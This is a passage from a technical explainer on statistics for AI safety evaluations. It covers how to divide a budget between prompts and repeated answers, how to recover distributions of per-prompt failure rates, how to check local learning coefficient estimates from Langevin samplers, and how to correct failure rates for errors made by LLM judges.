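Asking 100 prompts 50 times each gives a standard error almost five times as large as asking 5,000 prompts once. A tester can easily make the mistake of treating the 5,000 answers from 100 prompts as independent, which gives a standard error of 0.42 points instead of the correct 2.0. Taking the standard deviation of the observed rates for each prompt and dividing it by the square root of the number of prompts gives the right standard error for any number of answers per prompt.

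Repeated answers are worth more when good prompts are scarce or expensive. If writing and checking a new prompt costs as much as c answers, the most economical number of answers per prompt is

t = √(cW/V).

With the values above and c = 20, this gives t = 5. The benefit of each additional answer shrinks quickly, though. Miller works through a case in which the probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. For a fixed set of questions, collecting two answers to each instead of one reduces the variance by a third, and collecting four reduces it by half, but no number of answers can reduce it by more than two-thirds.

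Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce the noise. In the same case, if each answer is a single word, greedy decoding rounds every probability to 0 or 1. This removes W but triples V, from 1/12 to 1/4, and only new questions can reduce the error from V. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) found the same shift in comparisons between real models on a coding benchmark. The total noise stayed about the same, but most of it came from differences between questions at temperature 0.2 and from differences between repeated answers at 0.8.

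*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) compared several ways of dividing a test budget on MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions. Asking every question three times produced 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as adding new questions and, once those ran out, new wordings of the instructions. Differences between questions accounted for about 80% of the variance in this benchmark. Repeats would probably help more with safety prompts that a model answers inconsistently.

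Repeated answers also help more when a tester compares two models on the same prompts. Prompts that are hard for one model tend to be hard for the other, so much of the variation between prompts cancels out. Wang found that the randomness of the answers was usually the larger source of noise in such comparisons, although all the data came from tests of correctness, not safety. Suppose two models both have the values above, and their failure probabilities have a correlation of 0.8 across prompts. With 1,000 prompts, going from one answer per prompt to ten reduces the standard error of the difference from 1.08 points to 0.51. The standard error of one model's score falls only from 0.95 to 0.67. If the tester had 10,000 prompts, one answer to each would reduce the standard error of the difference to 0.34 with the same number of answers.

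### When the list of prompts is the whole population

A company may have a list of 100 requests that caused trouble in the past and want to know only how a new model handles those. The results don't need to generalize to other prompts, so V/n drops out of the formula and only W/(nt) remains. In the example, the standard error is about 0.32 points for any design that divides 5,000 answers equally among all the requests on the list.

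If the tester samples n prompts from a fixed list of N, the term V/n shrinks by the factor 1 − n/N but does not disappear. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) analyzes the trade-off between prompts and repeats in tests of automated judges. Covering more of the list reduces the error from differences between items, while repeats reduce only the noise in each item's result.

The usual standard error is too large for a fixed list of prompts because it includes V. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, NIST found that the usual intervals were much wider than necessary for performance on those exact questions. Some pairs of models differed significantly on the fixed set but not on the larger population of questions it represents. The narrower interval requires at least two answers per prompt, because a single answer is not enough to separate W from V.

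When the list of prompts is fixed, the tester can also collect more answers for the prompts whose results vary most. *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* (2025) proposes a two-step version of Neyman allocation, a classical method from survey statistics. The tester first runs every prompt a few times, estimates the standard deviation of each prompt's results, and then divides the remaining budget in proportion to those estimates. A prompt that fails half the time therefore gets more of the remaining budget than one that gives the same result every time.

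The first round can give a poor estimate of how much a prompt's answers vary. A prompt that fails 10% of the time has a 59% chance of showing no failures in five answers. If none appear, its estimated standard deviation is zero and it gets no more answers. *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (2026) cites earlier work showing that noise from a small first round can make this method less efficient than giving every prompt the same number of answers.

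*Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes a more cautious program from the UK AI Security Institute, which keeps testing a prompt or group of prompts until its estimate is precise enough or has stopped improving. In nine trials with about 200 questions and up to 10 answers per question, it needed 57% to 97% fewer answers and changed the average score by 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the measured rate is below 1%, the program treats its margin of error as five times wider so that it does not stop before a rare event has had a chance to appear. None of the nine trials had a rate that low, and Pilditch tested this safeguard separately.

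### How the same data can ruin a histogram

A test that estimates the average well can give a badly wrong picture of the individual prompts. Suppose every prompt in a set of 1,000 has exactly a 10% chance of failure, and the tester collects five answers to each. The chance that a prompt shows no failure is 0.9⁵, or 59%. The expected results are:

| Failures in five answers | Observed rate | Number of prompts | True failure probability |
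|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 590 | 10% |
| 1 | 20% | 328 | 10% |
| 2 | 40% | 73 | 10% |
| 3 or more | 60% or more | 9 | 10% |

The average of the observed rates is still 10%, because the 410 rates that are too high, some by 30 points or more, balance the 590 that are 10 points too low. But a histogram of the same rates seems to show that 59% of prompts never fail and about 1% fail most of the time. All of that variation comes from having so few answers per prompt. The tail average from the previous section would also be wrong, because the observed failure rate over the worst 1% of prompts averages about 58%, while the true rate is 10%.

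The number of answers per prompt limits how finely a tester can measure each prompt's rate, and adding more prompts doesn't change that limit. With five answers each, even a million prompts would give a histogram with the same six possible values, from 0/5 to 5/5, though the proportion at each value would be estimated more precisely. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) explains that with t answers per prompt, a rate below 1/t will probably look like zero. The study needed to measure very small success rates on mathematics problems, so it aimed to collect at least 16,384 answers per problem.

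A simple correction recovers the spread of the distribution, though not its shape. The observed rates have variance V + W/t, so the tester can estimate W from the disagreement among answers to the same prompt and subtract W/t. In the example, the observed variance is 0.018 and W/t is 0.09/5, also 0.018. The difference is zero, which is the true variance between these prompts.

### What t answers can reveal

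The first section introduced the result that t answers per prompt reveal only the first t moments of the distribution, the averages of p, p² and so on up to pᵗ. The reason is short. A prompt with failure probability p produces exactly s failures in t answers with probability

(t choose s) × pˢ(1 − p)ᵗ⁻ˢ.

This expression contains no power of p higher than pᵗ when multiplied out. Averaging over all prompts replaces each power of p with the corresponding moment of p. The expected shares of prompts with 0, 1, …, t failures therefore depend only on the first t moments.

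Two different populations of prompts fit the budget example, in which failure rates have a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.2. In the first, 80% of prompts never fail and the other 20% fail half the time. In the second, 4.7% of prompts always fail and the rest fail about 5.6% of the time. With two answers per prompt, both populations produce two failures on 5% of prompts, one failure on 10% and none on 85%, so no analysis of those results can tell them apart.

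A third answer to each prompt can distinguish the two populations. All three answers fail on 2.5% of prompts in the first population and 4.7% in the second. With 1,500 prompts, that is about 38 prompts versus 71, a difference too large to be due to chance. A developer would want to know which population they have, because the prompts that always fail in the second are easy to find and fix.

Tian and colleagues estimate the moments with a simple formula. If Xᵢ is the number of failures among the t answers to prompt i, the estimate of the k-th moment is

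(1/n) × Σ (Xᵢ choose k) / (t choose k).

For one prompt, the estimate is the share of all groups of k answers in which every answer failed. The answers in any given group all fail with probability pᵢᵏ, so the estimate is correct on average. With k = 2 and t = 5, there are ten pairs of answers. A prompt with two failures has one pair in which both answers failed, so it contributes 1/10. A prompt with three failures has three such pairs and contributes 3/10. In the example where every prompt fails 10% of the time, these contributions average 0.01, which matches the true value of 0.1².

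### Recovering the distribution

To turn estimated moments into a distribution, Tian and colleagues divide the range from 0 to 1 into a fine grid of possible failure probabilities. A standard optimization program then assigns a share of the prompts to each grid point so that the resulting distribution's moments match the estimates as closely as possible. The shares can't be negative and must add up to 1.

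The error here is the *earth mover's distance*, the average amount the probabilities would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. If all prompts truly fail 10% of the time and the estimate puts them all at 15%, the distance is 0.05. With t answers per prompt, the raw histogram's error is of order 1/√t, however many prompts the tester uses, because each observed rate misses its true probability by roughly that much. The moment method's error is of order 1/t when there are enough prompts. Four times as many answers per prompt would then halve the histogram's error but divide the moment method's error by four.

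The proof relies on the fact that a polynomial of degree t can approximate any function that doesn't change too steeply, with an error of order 1/t. Two distributions with the same first t moments give the same average for every such polynomial, so they can't be far apart. But for every t, some pairs of distributions share their first t moments and are still at least 1/(2t) apart. No method can tell such a pair apart from t answers per prompt, so no method can have a worst-case error below 1/(4t). With five answers per prompt, this bound is 0.05, even with unlimited prompts.

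The upper guarantee is much weaker in practice. Its main term is π/t, or 0.63 for five answers, which is almost useless for quantities between 0 and 1. A second term grows roughly as 3ᵗ/√n, so keeping it the same size requires about nine times as many prompts for every extra answer.

Tests on data where the truth is known provide better evidence for the method. Tian and colleagues took 25,156 airline flights with at least 50 records each and treated those records as the true distribution of how often flights leave late. The method recovered that distribution closely from only 6 or 10 records per flight. They also studied the sexes of puppies in about 8,000 litters. The results were consistent with every puppy having about an even chance of being male, so the large differences between litters could be pure luck, as in the misleading histogram.

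Vinayak, Kong and colleagues (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Learning Populations of Parameters*, studied an alternative that doesn't use moments directly. Let nₛ be the number of prompts that failed exactly s times. The method looks for the distribution Q that makes the observed counts most likely, by maximizing

Σ nₛ × log(average over Q of (t choose s) × pˢ(1 − p)ᵗ⁻ˢ),

where the sum runs from s = 0 to t. A computer can solve this efficiently because the problem has no false peaks on which a search could get stuck.

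When t is at most of order log n, the error is again of order 1/t, so the maximum-likelihood method is as good as moment matching. When t is larger, the moment method fails because its estimates of the high moments are too noisy. The maximum-likelihood method still has an error of order 1/√(t log n), and Vinayak and colleagues prove that no method can improve on that order. Maximum likelihood is the better choice for most testers because it works in both cases and has no settings to tune.

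High moments are hard to use because powers such as p⁹ and p¹⁰ are nearly the same curve, so telling distributions apart requires extremely precise averages. *Sharper Bounds for Chebyshev Moment Matching, with Applications* (Musco, Rosenblatt and colleagues, 2024) explains that estimating a distribution to an accuracy of order 1/k by matching k ordinary moments requires the errors in those moments to shrink exponentially with k. Averages of Chebyshev polynomials, which combine the same powers into curves that differ more from one another, tolerate much more noise. The paper uses this to prove that the maximum-likelihood method is optimal over a wider range of t than Vinayak and colleagues had shown.

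With two answers per prompt, neither method can distinguish the two populations from the previous subsection, because both fit the answers equally well. A maximum-likelihood program may return either one or something in between. Vinayak and colleagues note that many distributions can share the best fit, so a tester who publishes the curve should check how much it could change without fitting the data worse. For an important quantity, such as the share of prompts that fail more than half the time, the tester may need to report a range.

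The earth mover's distance is also a poor guide to safety when failures are rare. Models A and B from the first section both fail 1% of the time and are as different as two models with that average can be, but their distributions are only 0.02 apart. An estimated distribution can therefore be accurate to within 0.02 and still miss every prompt that always fails.

Assuming a shape for the distribution can give much better results from few answers, if the assumption is reasonable. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) fits beta mixtures, a flexible family of smooth curves, to the success rates of language models. From five attempts per task, it predicted scores that depend on 60 attempts. On 3,600 tasks from GPQA, the average error fell from 13.65 points with raw success rates to 1.42. On mathematics problems, where each fit had only 30 to 53 tasks, it fell from 14.77 to 6.55. The raw rates did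 better on two of the three datasets when the score needed no more attempts than the researchers had collected. (The section "Predicting the result of many attempts from a few" takes up such predictions.)

### Choosing n and t from the claim

To estimate the average over a large population of prompts, the tester should use as many different prompts as possible and collect one answer to each, or use the cost formula if prompts are expensive. The prompts have to be distinct requests, not rewordings of a few.

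If a claim is about the average on a fixed list of prompts, every prompt should get the same number of answers, and at least two. More answers always make the estimate more precise, because the choice of prompts adds no variation.

Testers need at least two answers per prompt to tell whether failures are spread out or concentrated. In the budget example, asking 2,500 prompts twice instead of 5,000 once raises the standard error of the average only from 0.42 points to 0.51. It also lets the tester estimate the standard deviation between prompts, 0.2, with a standard error of about 0.01. Two answers per prompt are therefore a better default than one, unless the tester needs the most precise average possible.

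A claim about the shape of the distribution requires more answers per prompt. Five to ten answers on each of several thousand prompts, analyzed by maximum likelihood, can give a reasonable picture of common failure probabilities. The number of answers per prompt, t, should depend on the smallest difference in failure probability that matters, because differences much smaller than 1/t may not show up however large the number of prompts, n, is.

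The precision of a failure estimate for a particular prompt depends only on t, the number of answers per prompt. If a prompt fails about 10% of the time, 100 answers give an estimate with a standard error of 3 percentage points. Answers to other prompts help only if the tester assumes that the prompts are similar. Few testers can collect 100 answers to every prompt, so they usually search for the worst prompts in two rounds, first asking many prompts a few times, then asking those that failed most often many more times. Only the second round's answers should count toward those prompts' failure rates. In the example where all 1,000 prompts fail 10% of the time, the nine that failed at least three times out of five would look like the worst, but they would fail about 10% of the time in a second round.

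## Checking a number that comes from an approximate sampler

When a tester samples answers from a language model at the settings that users get, the samples come from the right distribution, so taking more of them brings the estimate closer to the truth. The local learning coefficient (LLC), the measure of a network's effective complexity from the first section, depends on an average over nearby parameter values, which researchers can draw only with an approximate sampler. These samples follow a slightly wrong distribution, and taking more of them doesn't correct it. How much this matters depends on what the researcher calculates from the samples.

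### How a sampler's error reaches the result

If a sampler draws from the wrong distribution, the average of a quantity is wrong only by as much as the error shifts that quantity's mean. Suppose the true loss is always 0.5, and a sampler returns 0.4 half the time and 0.6 the other half. The average is still 0.5, even though every draw is off by 0.1.

Errors don't always cancel, so a researcher needs a limit on the worst case. *On choosing and bounding probability metrics* (Gibbs and Su, 2002) reviews ten ways to measure how far apart two distributions are, two of which directly give limits on the error of an average.

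The *total variation distance*, δ, is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event. If a quantity always lies between a and b, its averages under the two distributions differ by at most (b − a) × δ.

The earth mover's distance from the previous section is also called the *Wasserstein distance*, written d. If a quantity changes by at most K when a draw moves by one unit, its average is off by at most K × d.

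A sampler can do well on Wasserstein distance and badly on total variation distance. *Quantitative bounds for Markov chain convergence* (2011) describes a distribution between 0 and 1 that is even except for many fine ripples. With 1,000 ripples, its Wasserstein distance from an even distribution is only about 0.00016, but its total variation distance is 0.32. Draws from it would give a good average for any quantity that changes slowly, but a bad estimate of how often a draw falls on the crest of a ripple.

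If one draw in 1,000 lands 1,000 units too high, the total variation distance is only 0.001, but the mean is off by one unit. A small total variation distance therefore limits the error in the mean much less when the quantity has no upper bound. *Data Assimilation* (2015) shows that if only the quantity's average square is bounded, a total variation distance of δ can produce an error of order √δ instead of δ.

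Tail averages are more sensitive than means. The Wasserstein distance between two loss distributions equals the average gap between their quantiles, taken over all levels from 0 to 1. A tail average over the worst share s uses only the top s of those levels and divides by s. In the worst case the whole gap lies there, so

error in the tail average ≤ d/s.

*A Wasserstein distance approach for concentration of empirical risk estimates* (Prashanth and Bhat, 2019) proves this limit, and *A Distribution Optimization Framework for Confidence Bounds of Risk Measures* (2023) shows that some errors reach it.

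For example, suppose 99% of cases have a loss of 0.1 and 1% have a loss of 1, but the sampler only returns cases with a loss of 0.1. The Wasserstein distance between the sampled and true loss distributions is then 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.009.

| Summary | True value | Sampled value | Error | Limit on the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean loss | 0.109 | 0.1 | 0.009 | 0.009 |
| Mean over the worst 10% | 0.19 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
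| Mean over the worst 1% | 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The same draws give a mean that is 8% too low and a tail average that is 90% too low.

The division by s also affects developers who train models on tail averages. In *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) train a model to improve the average reward of its worst answers, and let the user choose what share of answers counts as the worst. Their formula divides an average shortfall by that share, which magnifies any error in the shortfall in the same way.

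### What the local learning coefficient measures

Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, define the LLC by counting the parameter settings that are almost as good as the trained one. Let w\* be the trained setting, and let vol(ε) be the volume of nearby settings whose loss is within ε of the loss at w\*. As the tolerance ε shrinks toward zero,

vol(ε) ≈ c × ε^λ × (−log ε)^(m − 1),

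where c is a constant and m is a whole number called the multiplicity. The exponent λ is the LLC, and it measures how fast the volume of near-optimal settings shrinks as the tolerance falls. When m = 1, the last factor disappears, and halving the tolerance divides the volume by 2^λ. Specifying a good enough setting then takes λ more bits of information.

At an ordinary bowl-shaped minimum, λ is half the number of parameters. For two parameters with loss w₁² + w₂², the settings with loss within ε of the minimum fill a disc of area πε, so λ = 1. For the loss w₁²w₂⁴, λ is 1/4. Halving ε removes half the area in the first case and about 16% in the second.

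Neural networks are more like the second case, because many changes to their parameters don't affect the output. For instance, if a unit's outgoing weights are all zero, its incoming weights can take any value. Researchers call such minima *degenerate*. More degenerate minima have a lower LLC, which can be far below half the number of parameters.

### The estimator and its multiplier

Nobody can measure a volume in millions of dimensions directly. Lau and colleagues instead estimate the LLC from an average:

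estimated LLC = nβ × (average sampled loss − loss at w\*).

Here n is the number of training examples and β is usually 1/log n. The samples should come from a distribution that gives each setting w a probability proportional to

exp(−nβ × loss(w) − (γ/2) × ‖w − w\*‖²).

The first term makes settings with high loss rare. The second keeps the samples close to w\*, and γ sets how strongly.

A short calculation, with m = 1 and the second term left out, shows why this recovers λ. Let x be the excess loss, which is the loss minus its value at w\*. The volume of settings with excess loss up to x scales as x^λ, so the density of settings at x scales as x^(λ − 1). Multiplying this density by the weight e^(−nβx) gives a gamma distribution with mean λ/(nβ), so multiplying the average excess loss by nβ gives λ.

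The formula uses only the average loss of the draws, so the estimate can be correct even if the sampler gets other things wrong. For example, with the loss w₁² + w₂², a sampler that visits only the half of the disc where w₁ is positive will still find the correct average. The sampler can also miss every distant setting that works equally well, such as the copies of a network made by swapping two of its units, because the LLC describes only the neighborhood of w\*. The pull toward w\* is included to keep the sampler in that neighborhood.

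But that average has to be very accurate. With n = 1,000,000 and β = 1/log n, the multiplier nβ is about 72,400, so an error of 0.0001 in the average loss shifts the estimate by about 7. If the true LLC is 100, the average excess loss is only 0.0014, and this error changes the estimate by about 7%. One draw in 10,000 with a loss that is too high by 1 would cause it.

The multiplier also scales any error in the loss at w\*. Lau and colleagues calculate that loss on the whole dataset. The benchmark in *From Global to Local*, described below, uses a single batch of 500 examples, which is safe only if the loss hardly varies between examples. If the standard deviation between examples were 0.01, the batch would have a standard error of about 0.00045, and an error of that size would move the LLC estimate by about 32.

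Some researchers choose a much smaller multiplier. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) sets nβ to 1.77 in a test on strings of brackets, so an error of 0.0001 in the loss would hardly matter. But the samples also spread farther from w\*. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) explains that a large nβ keeps the estimate local and reduces its bias but makes it noisier, while a very small nβ can let the sampler move into the region around a different minimum.

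### Langevin sampling, step by step

The standard sampler is *stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics*, which Max Welling and Yee Whye Teh introduced in 2011. It resembles ordinary training with added noise:

1. Start at the trained setting w\*.
2. Pick a random batch of training examples. Calculate the average loss on the batch and its gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest.
3. Record the loss.
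4. Change the parameters by (h/2) × [γ(w\* − w) − nβ × gradient] plus random noise. The step size is h, and each parameter gets its own normally distributed noise with variance h.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 thousands of times.
6. Discard the early part of the run, called the *burn-in*, and average the remaining losses. Subtract the loss at w\* and multiply by nβ.

The gradient moves the parameters downhill, and the noise pushes them away from the minimum. With infinitely small steps and gradients from the full dataset, the two together would produce the intended distribution in the long run. Real runs use finite steps and small batches, so they only approximate it.

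A one-parameter example shows how the step size h biases the estimate. Suppose nβ times the excess loss is aw²/2, where a is the curvature, with no pull toward w\* and no batch noise. The true LLC is 0.5, but after many steps the sampler's estimate settles at 0.5/(1 − ha/4).

| Step size × steepness (ha) | Expected estimate at step 1,000 | Expected estimate after very many steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
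| 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 5 | Grows without limit | Grows without limit |

If the steps are too small, the sampler ends the run close to its starting point, and the estimate is too low. If they are too large, it keeps overshooting the minimum, and the estimate is too high. A real network has both steep and flat directions, so a single step size can be too large for some parameters and too small for others. *Preconditioned* samplers reduce this problem by giving each parameter its own step size, based on its recent gradients. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) uses a preconditioned sampler to estimate LLCs in reinforcement learning, with regret (how far the agent falls short of the best possible reward) in place of the loss.

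### Tests against known answers

Lau and colleagues first showed that the method recovered the true LLC in toy models with two parameters, and that repeated runs gave similar estimates in models with about 2 million parameters. In *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale*, Furman and Lau (2024) then compared Langevin sampling with a version that uses the full dataset and applies a Metropolis correction, which accepts or rejects each step. On a network with about 800 weights, the two gave nearly the same estimates for datasets of 100 to 100,000 examples, and the Langevin sampler was much faster. The correction removes errors caused by large steps, so the agreement suggests that those errors were small. The agreement is weaker evidence that the samplers ran long enough, since both used the same small step size and could both have stopped too early.

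A better test uses larger networks whose LLC is known exactly. A *deep linear network* multiplies its input by one matrix after another, with no other operation in between. It can compute only what a single matrix could, but its many layers create degenerate minima like those of ordinary networks. In 2024, Miki Aoyagi published a formula for the lowest LLC among the best settings of such a network. Lau and colleagues found that their estimates were close to the formula's value in networks with up to 100 million parameters. However, they estimated the LLC at randomly chosen minima, where the true value could have been higher than the formula's.

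Rohan Hitchcock and Jesse Hoogland removed this uncertainty in *From Global to Local* (July 2025, later revised) by constructing minima whose exact LLC they could calculate. "Special" minima are the most degenerate and have the lowest LLC, while "generic" minima are usually less degenerate. The networks with special minima had about 100,000 to 100 million parameters. Those with generic minima had only about 10,000, because calculating the exact LLC of generic minima becomes too slow in larger networks.

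The experiments tested five samplers: plain Langevin sampling, two preconditioned versions (RMSPropSGLD and AdamSGLD), and two that use momentum (SGHMC and SGNHT). Each run took 50,000 steps and used the last 10% for the estimate. The main measure was the relative error, (true LLC − estimate)/true LLC.

Every sampler had an average relative error near zero at some step size. The two preconditioned samplers were accurate over a wider range of step sizes, and their estimates varied less for a given average error. With plain Langevin sampling, many runs failed numerically at the step sizes where the average error was close to zero. The advantage of preconditioning was less clear in the smallest networks with special minima, and it shrank again at 100 million parameters.

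Many researchers only want to know whether the LLC rises or falls during training, so the benchmark also measures *order preservation*, the share of pairs of networks that the estimates put in the right order. In the larger networks, the preconditioned samplers did better on this measure too. They got the order right at smaller step sizes than they needed for accurate values. This makes sense because estimates that are all too low by the same percentage are still in the right order.

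The bias can depend on the type of minimum. Plain Langevin sampling gave estimates that were too low at special minima but accurate at generic ones. The preconditioned samplers gave estimates that were too high at generic minima, and Hitchcock and Hoogland have no explanation for this. Such a bias can reverse a comparison. If a sampler's estimates are 20% too low at special minima and correct at generic ones, a network with a true LLC of 100 at a special minimum will score 80 and rank below a network with a true LLC of 90 at a generic one.

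They also estimated the LLC of single attention heads, which are components of a language model, in a four-layer model at different points in training. RMSPropSGLD gave consistent curves over several step sizes, but plain Langevin sampling did not. When the step size was too large, RMSPropSGLD returned an error value instead of a number. Plain Langevin sampling could return a plausible but wrong estimate with no obvious warning. Nobody knows the true LLC of these heads, so the test shows that RMSPropSGLD was more stable but not that it was accurate.

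A more recent test had much worse results. Sergeant-Perthuis, Tsigaridas and Tsukahara (2026), in *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models*, found a way to calculate exact LLCs for models with two parameters. They applied it to tiny networks that repeat the same layer several times and raise each layer's output to a fixed power before passing it on. They then estimated the same LLCs by Langevin sampling, with five runs of 10,000 steps each. For the networks that square the output, the results were:

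| Layers | Exact LLC | Langevin estimate | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.750 | 0.677 | 9.7% |
| 2 | 0.250 | 0.154 | 38.4% |
| 3 | 0.107 | 0.038 | 64.5% |
| 4 | 0.050 | 0.014 | 72.0% |
| 5 | 0.024 | 0.006 | 75.2% |

The estimates were too low in all 12 cases that produced a number, including those with higher powers. For any one power, they fell with depth, as the true values do. But among the networks with two or more layers, 3 of the 36 pairs came out in the wrong order, all between different powers. With two layers, for instance, cubing has a true LLC of 0.188 and an estimate of 0.081, while the fourth power has a true LLC of 0.150 and an estimate of 0.093.

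Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues used the same settings throughout, and steps that are too small for such flat minima could produce this pattern. The test therefore shows how wrong an untuned estimate can be, even with only two parameters, but not that a well-tuned sampler would fail.

### What remains unproved

Mathematicians have proved that Langevin sampling converges to the right distribution under certain conditions, but deep linear networks do not meet the conditions in the proofs that Hitchcock and Hoogland surveyed. Those proofs generally require that the gradient grow at most linearly with distance from the minimum. In a linear network with N layers, the loss is a polynomial of degree 2N, so with two or more layers the gradient grows at least as fast as the cube of the distance. Far from the minimum, a step can overshoot and land even farther away. Earlier researchers proved that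 the version with full gradients diverges under such conditions.

The theorem behind the estimator has a similar gap. Under the theorem, the estimate's bias disappears as n grows if the samples come from a bounded region, but in practice the pull toward w\* makes distant settings unlikely without ruling them out. Nobody has yet explained why the samplers work as well as they do, or what determines the region they effectively explore.

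Good results on linear networks may also not carry over to language models. In a linear network, the LLC always equals half the number of independent directions in which the loss rises. In other networks it can be lower, so linear networks don't include every kind of degeneracy. The polynomial networks above have kinds of degeneracy that linear ones lack, and the sampler did badly on them, though its settings may be the cause.

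### What the LLC leaves out

Even a perfect estimate of λ leaves out most of the geometry around w\*. For example, it doesn't include the constant c. The losses w² and 1,000,000w² both have an LLC of 1/2, but for any tolerance, the range of acceptable settings is 1,000 times as wide for the first. The estimate also doesn't show which directions are flat. The LLC is 1 both for two parameters with a quadratic loss each and for four parameters with a loss of w⁴ each.

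A low LLC doesn't mean the network computes something simple. Lau and colleagues build a one-parameter model that blends two functions, one that returns its input unchanged and one that looks up answers in a random table. The simple function has an LLC of 1/2 and the random table has an LLC of 1/16, because of how the parameter controls the blend. They therefore describe the LLC as the complexity of a solution for a particular model, not of the task.

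Samples that give an accurate LLC may also be unsuitable for other purposes. For example, a safety researcher might use them to estimate how often a small random change to the parameters would stop a model from refusing harmful requests. That estimate depends on which directions the sampler explores, and two samplers with the same average loss can explore very different directions.

### Practical checks

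The most useful check is to repeat the estimate over a wide range of step sizes. In the one-parameter example, the estimate is stable when ha is around 0.01 and changes at either end of the range. A researcher should look for a similar stable range and distrust any estimate from outside it.

Lau and colleagues also suggest calculating how often a Metropolis correction would accept the sampler's steps, without actually rejecting any, and aiming for 90% to 95%. A lower rate is a sign of numerical errors and calls for smaller steps. (The paper's written instructions have this backwards and recommend larger ones.)

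A plot of the loss at every step, called a *loss trace*, can reveal several other problems. The loss should rise from its starting value and then level off, and only the level part should count toward the average. Even a slow upward slope can mean the estimate is much too low. In the bracket test, *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* averages all the steps, including the burn-in, which is 100 of the 160 steps in estimates for a single attention head. Its LLC values are therefore probably too low, although comparisons between them may still be informative.

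Sudden spikes in the trace suggest the steps are too large. If the loss falls below its starting value, the sampler has found better settings than w\*, and the estimate can be negative. A stronger pull toward w\* (a larger γ) prevents this, but too strong a pull hides the shape of the loss. Lau and colleagues recommend keeping γ between 1 and 10 and using smaller steps in a longer run.

Running the sampler several times from w\* with different random noise shows how much the estimate varies by chance. Each run is called a *chain*. Vehtari, Gelman and colleagues (2019), in *Rank-normalization, folding, and localization*, recommend running at least four chains and comparing them with a statistic called R-hat. After each chain is split in half to detect drift, R-hat divides the spread of all the pooled draws by the typical spread within one chain. A value near 1 means the chains agree, and they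 accept only values below 1.01.

The traditional version of R-hat can miss errors that affect only the tails. In one simulation, one chain in four had the right mean but only a third of the variance of the others, and the traditional R-hat didn't detect it. A revised version fixes this by replacing the draws with their ranks and separately comparing how far the draws lie from the median.

R-hat works best when the chains start from very different places. For the LLC, they all start at w\*, so they can agree simply because none has gone far enough. Chains that all use the same oversized step can also agree on a wrong answer. In the one-parameter example, chains with ha = 1 would pass the R-hat test and give 0.67 instead of 0.5. Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues averaged five chains, and their estimates were still up to 75% too low.

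Testing a sampler on a problem with a known answer can catch errors that the chains share. Before using the sampler on a language model, a researcher can run the same code on a deep linear network of similar size and compare the result with the exact value, at both special and generic minima if the exact calculation is feasible. The step size then needs retuning for the language model, because the best value changes with network size.

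Successive draws are similar to each other, so a long chain can contain much less information than the same number of independent draws. The *effective sample size* is the number of independent draws that would give an equally precise estimate. If the correlation between draws is 0.99 one step apart and shrinks by the same factor with each further step, 5,000 draws estimate the mean only about as precisely as 25 independent ones. Vehtari and colleagues recommend an effective sample size above 400.

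For the LLC, bias is often a bigger concern than a small effective sample size. If the true LLC is 100, the gamma distribution above implies a standard error of about 0.5 with 400 effective draws and about 2 with 25, not counting the extra noise from batches. A bad step size can easily cause a larger error than that.

The center and the tails of a distribution need separate effective sample sizes, because a sampler can explore one well and the other badly. Vehtari and colleagues call these the bulk and the tail effective sample size. *Weak Factor Recovery in Sparse Bayesian Factor Models* (2026) reports both, and its tail figure is the smaller of the effective sample sizes at the 5% and 95% quantiles. The bulk figure is more relevant to an LLC, which depends on an average. A claim about the worst 1% of nearby settings would need an effective sample size calculated at the 99% quantile. Even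 that figure can't reveal a region that no chain has visited, like the bad 1% of cases in the first example.

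## Correcting a failure rate for the judge's errors

The judge in a large safety test is usually another language model, because people are slow and expensive. Its error rate can be higher than the failure rate it is supposed to measure. An evaluator can check the judge by asking people to label some of the answers it has already labeled, much as a researcher can check a sampler on a problem with a known answer.

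### Sensitivity, specificity and the correction

A judge can miss a harmful answer or flag a harmless one. *Sensitivity* is the share of harmful answers that the judge flags, and *specificity* is the share of harmless answers that it passes. The false-alarm rate, which is the share of harmless answers that it flags, is 1 − specificity.

Let p̄ be the true failure rate, Se the sensitivity and Sp the specificity. The judge correctly flags a share Se × p̄ of all answers and wrongly flags a share (1 − Sp) × (1 − p̄). The observed rate r is the sum:

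r = Se × p̄ + (1 − Sp) × (1 − p̄).

Solving for p̄ gives

p̄ = (r + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1).

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for language-model judges. Suppose a judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99%, and the model's true failure rate is 20%. The judge correctly flags 18% of all answers and wrongly flags another 0.8%, so r is 18.8%. The correction gives (0.188 − 0.01)/(0.90 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.20, which is the true rate. Without the correction, this judge's reported rate is too low when the true rate is above about 9% and too high when it is below that.

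The denominator, Se + Sp − 1, is *Youden's J*. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that flags answers at random. Dividing by J magnifies any error in the numerator, by a factor of ten when J = 0.1.

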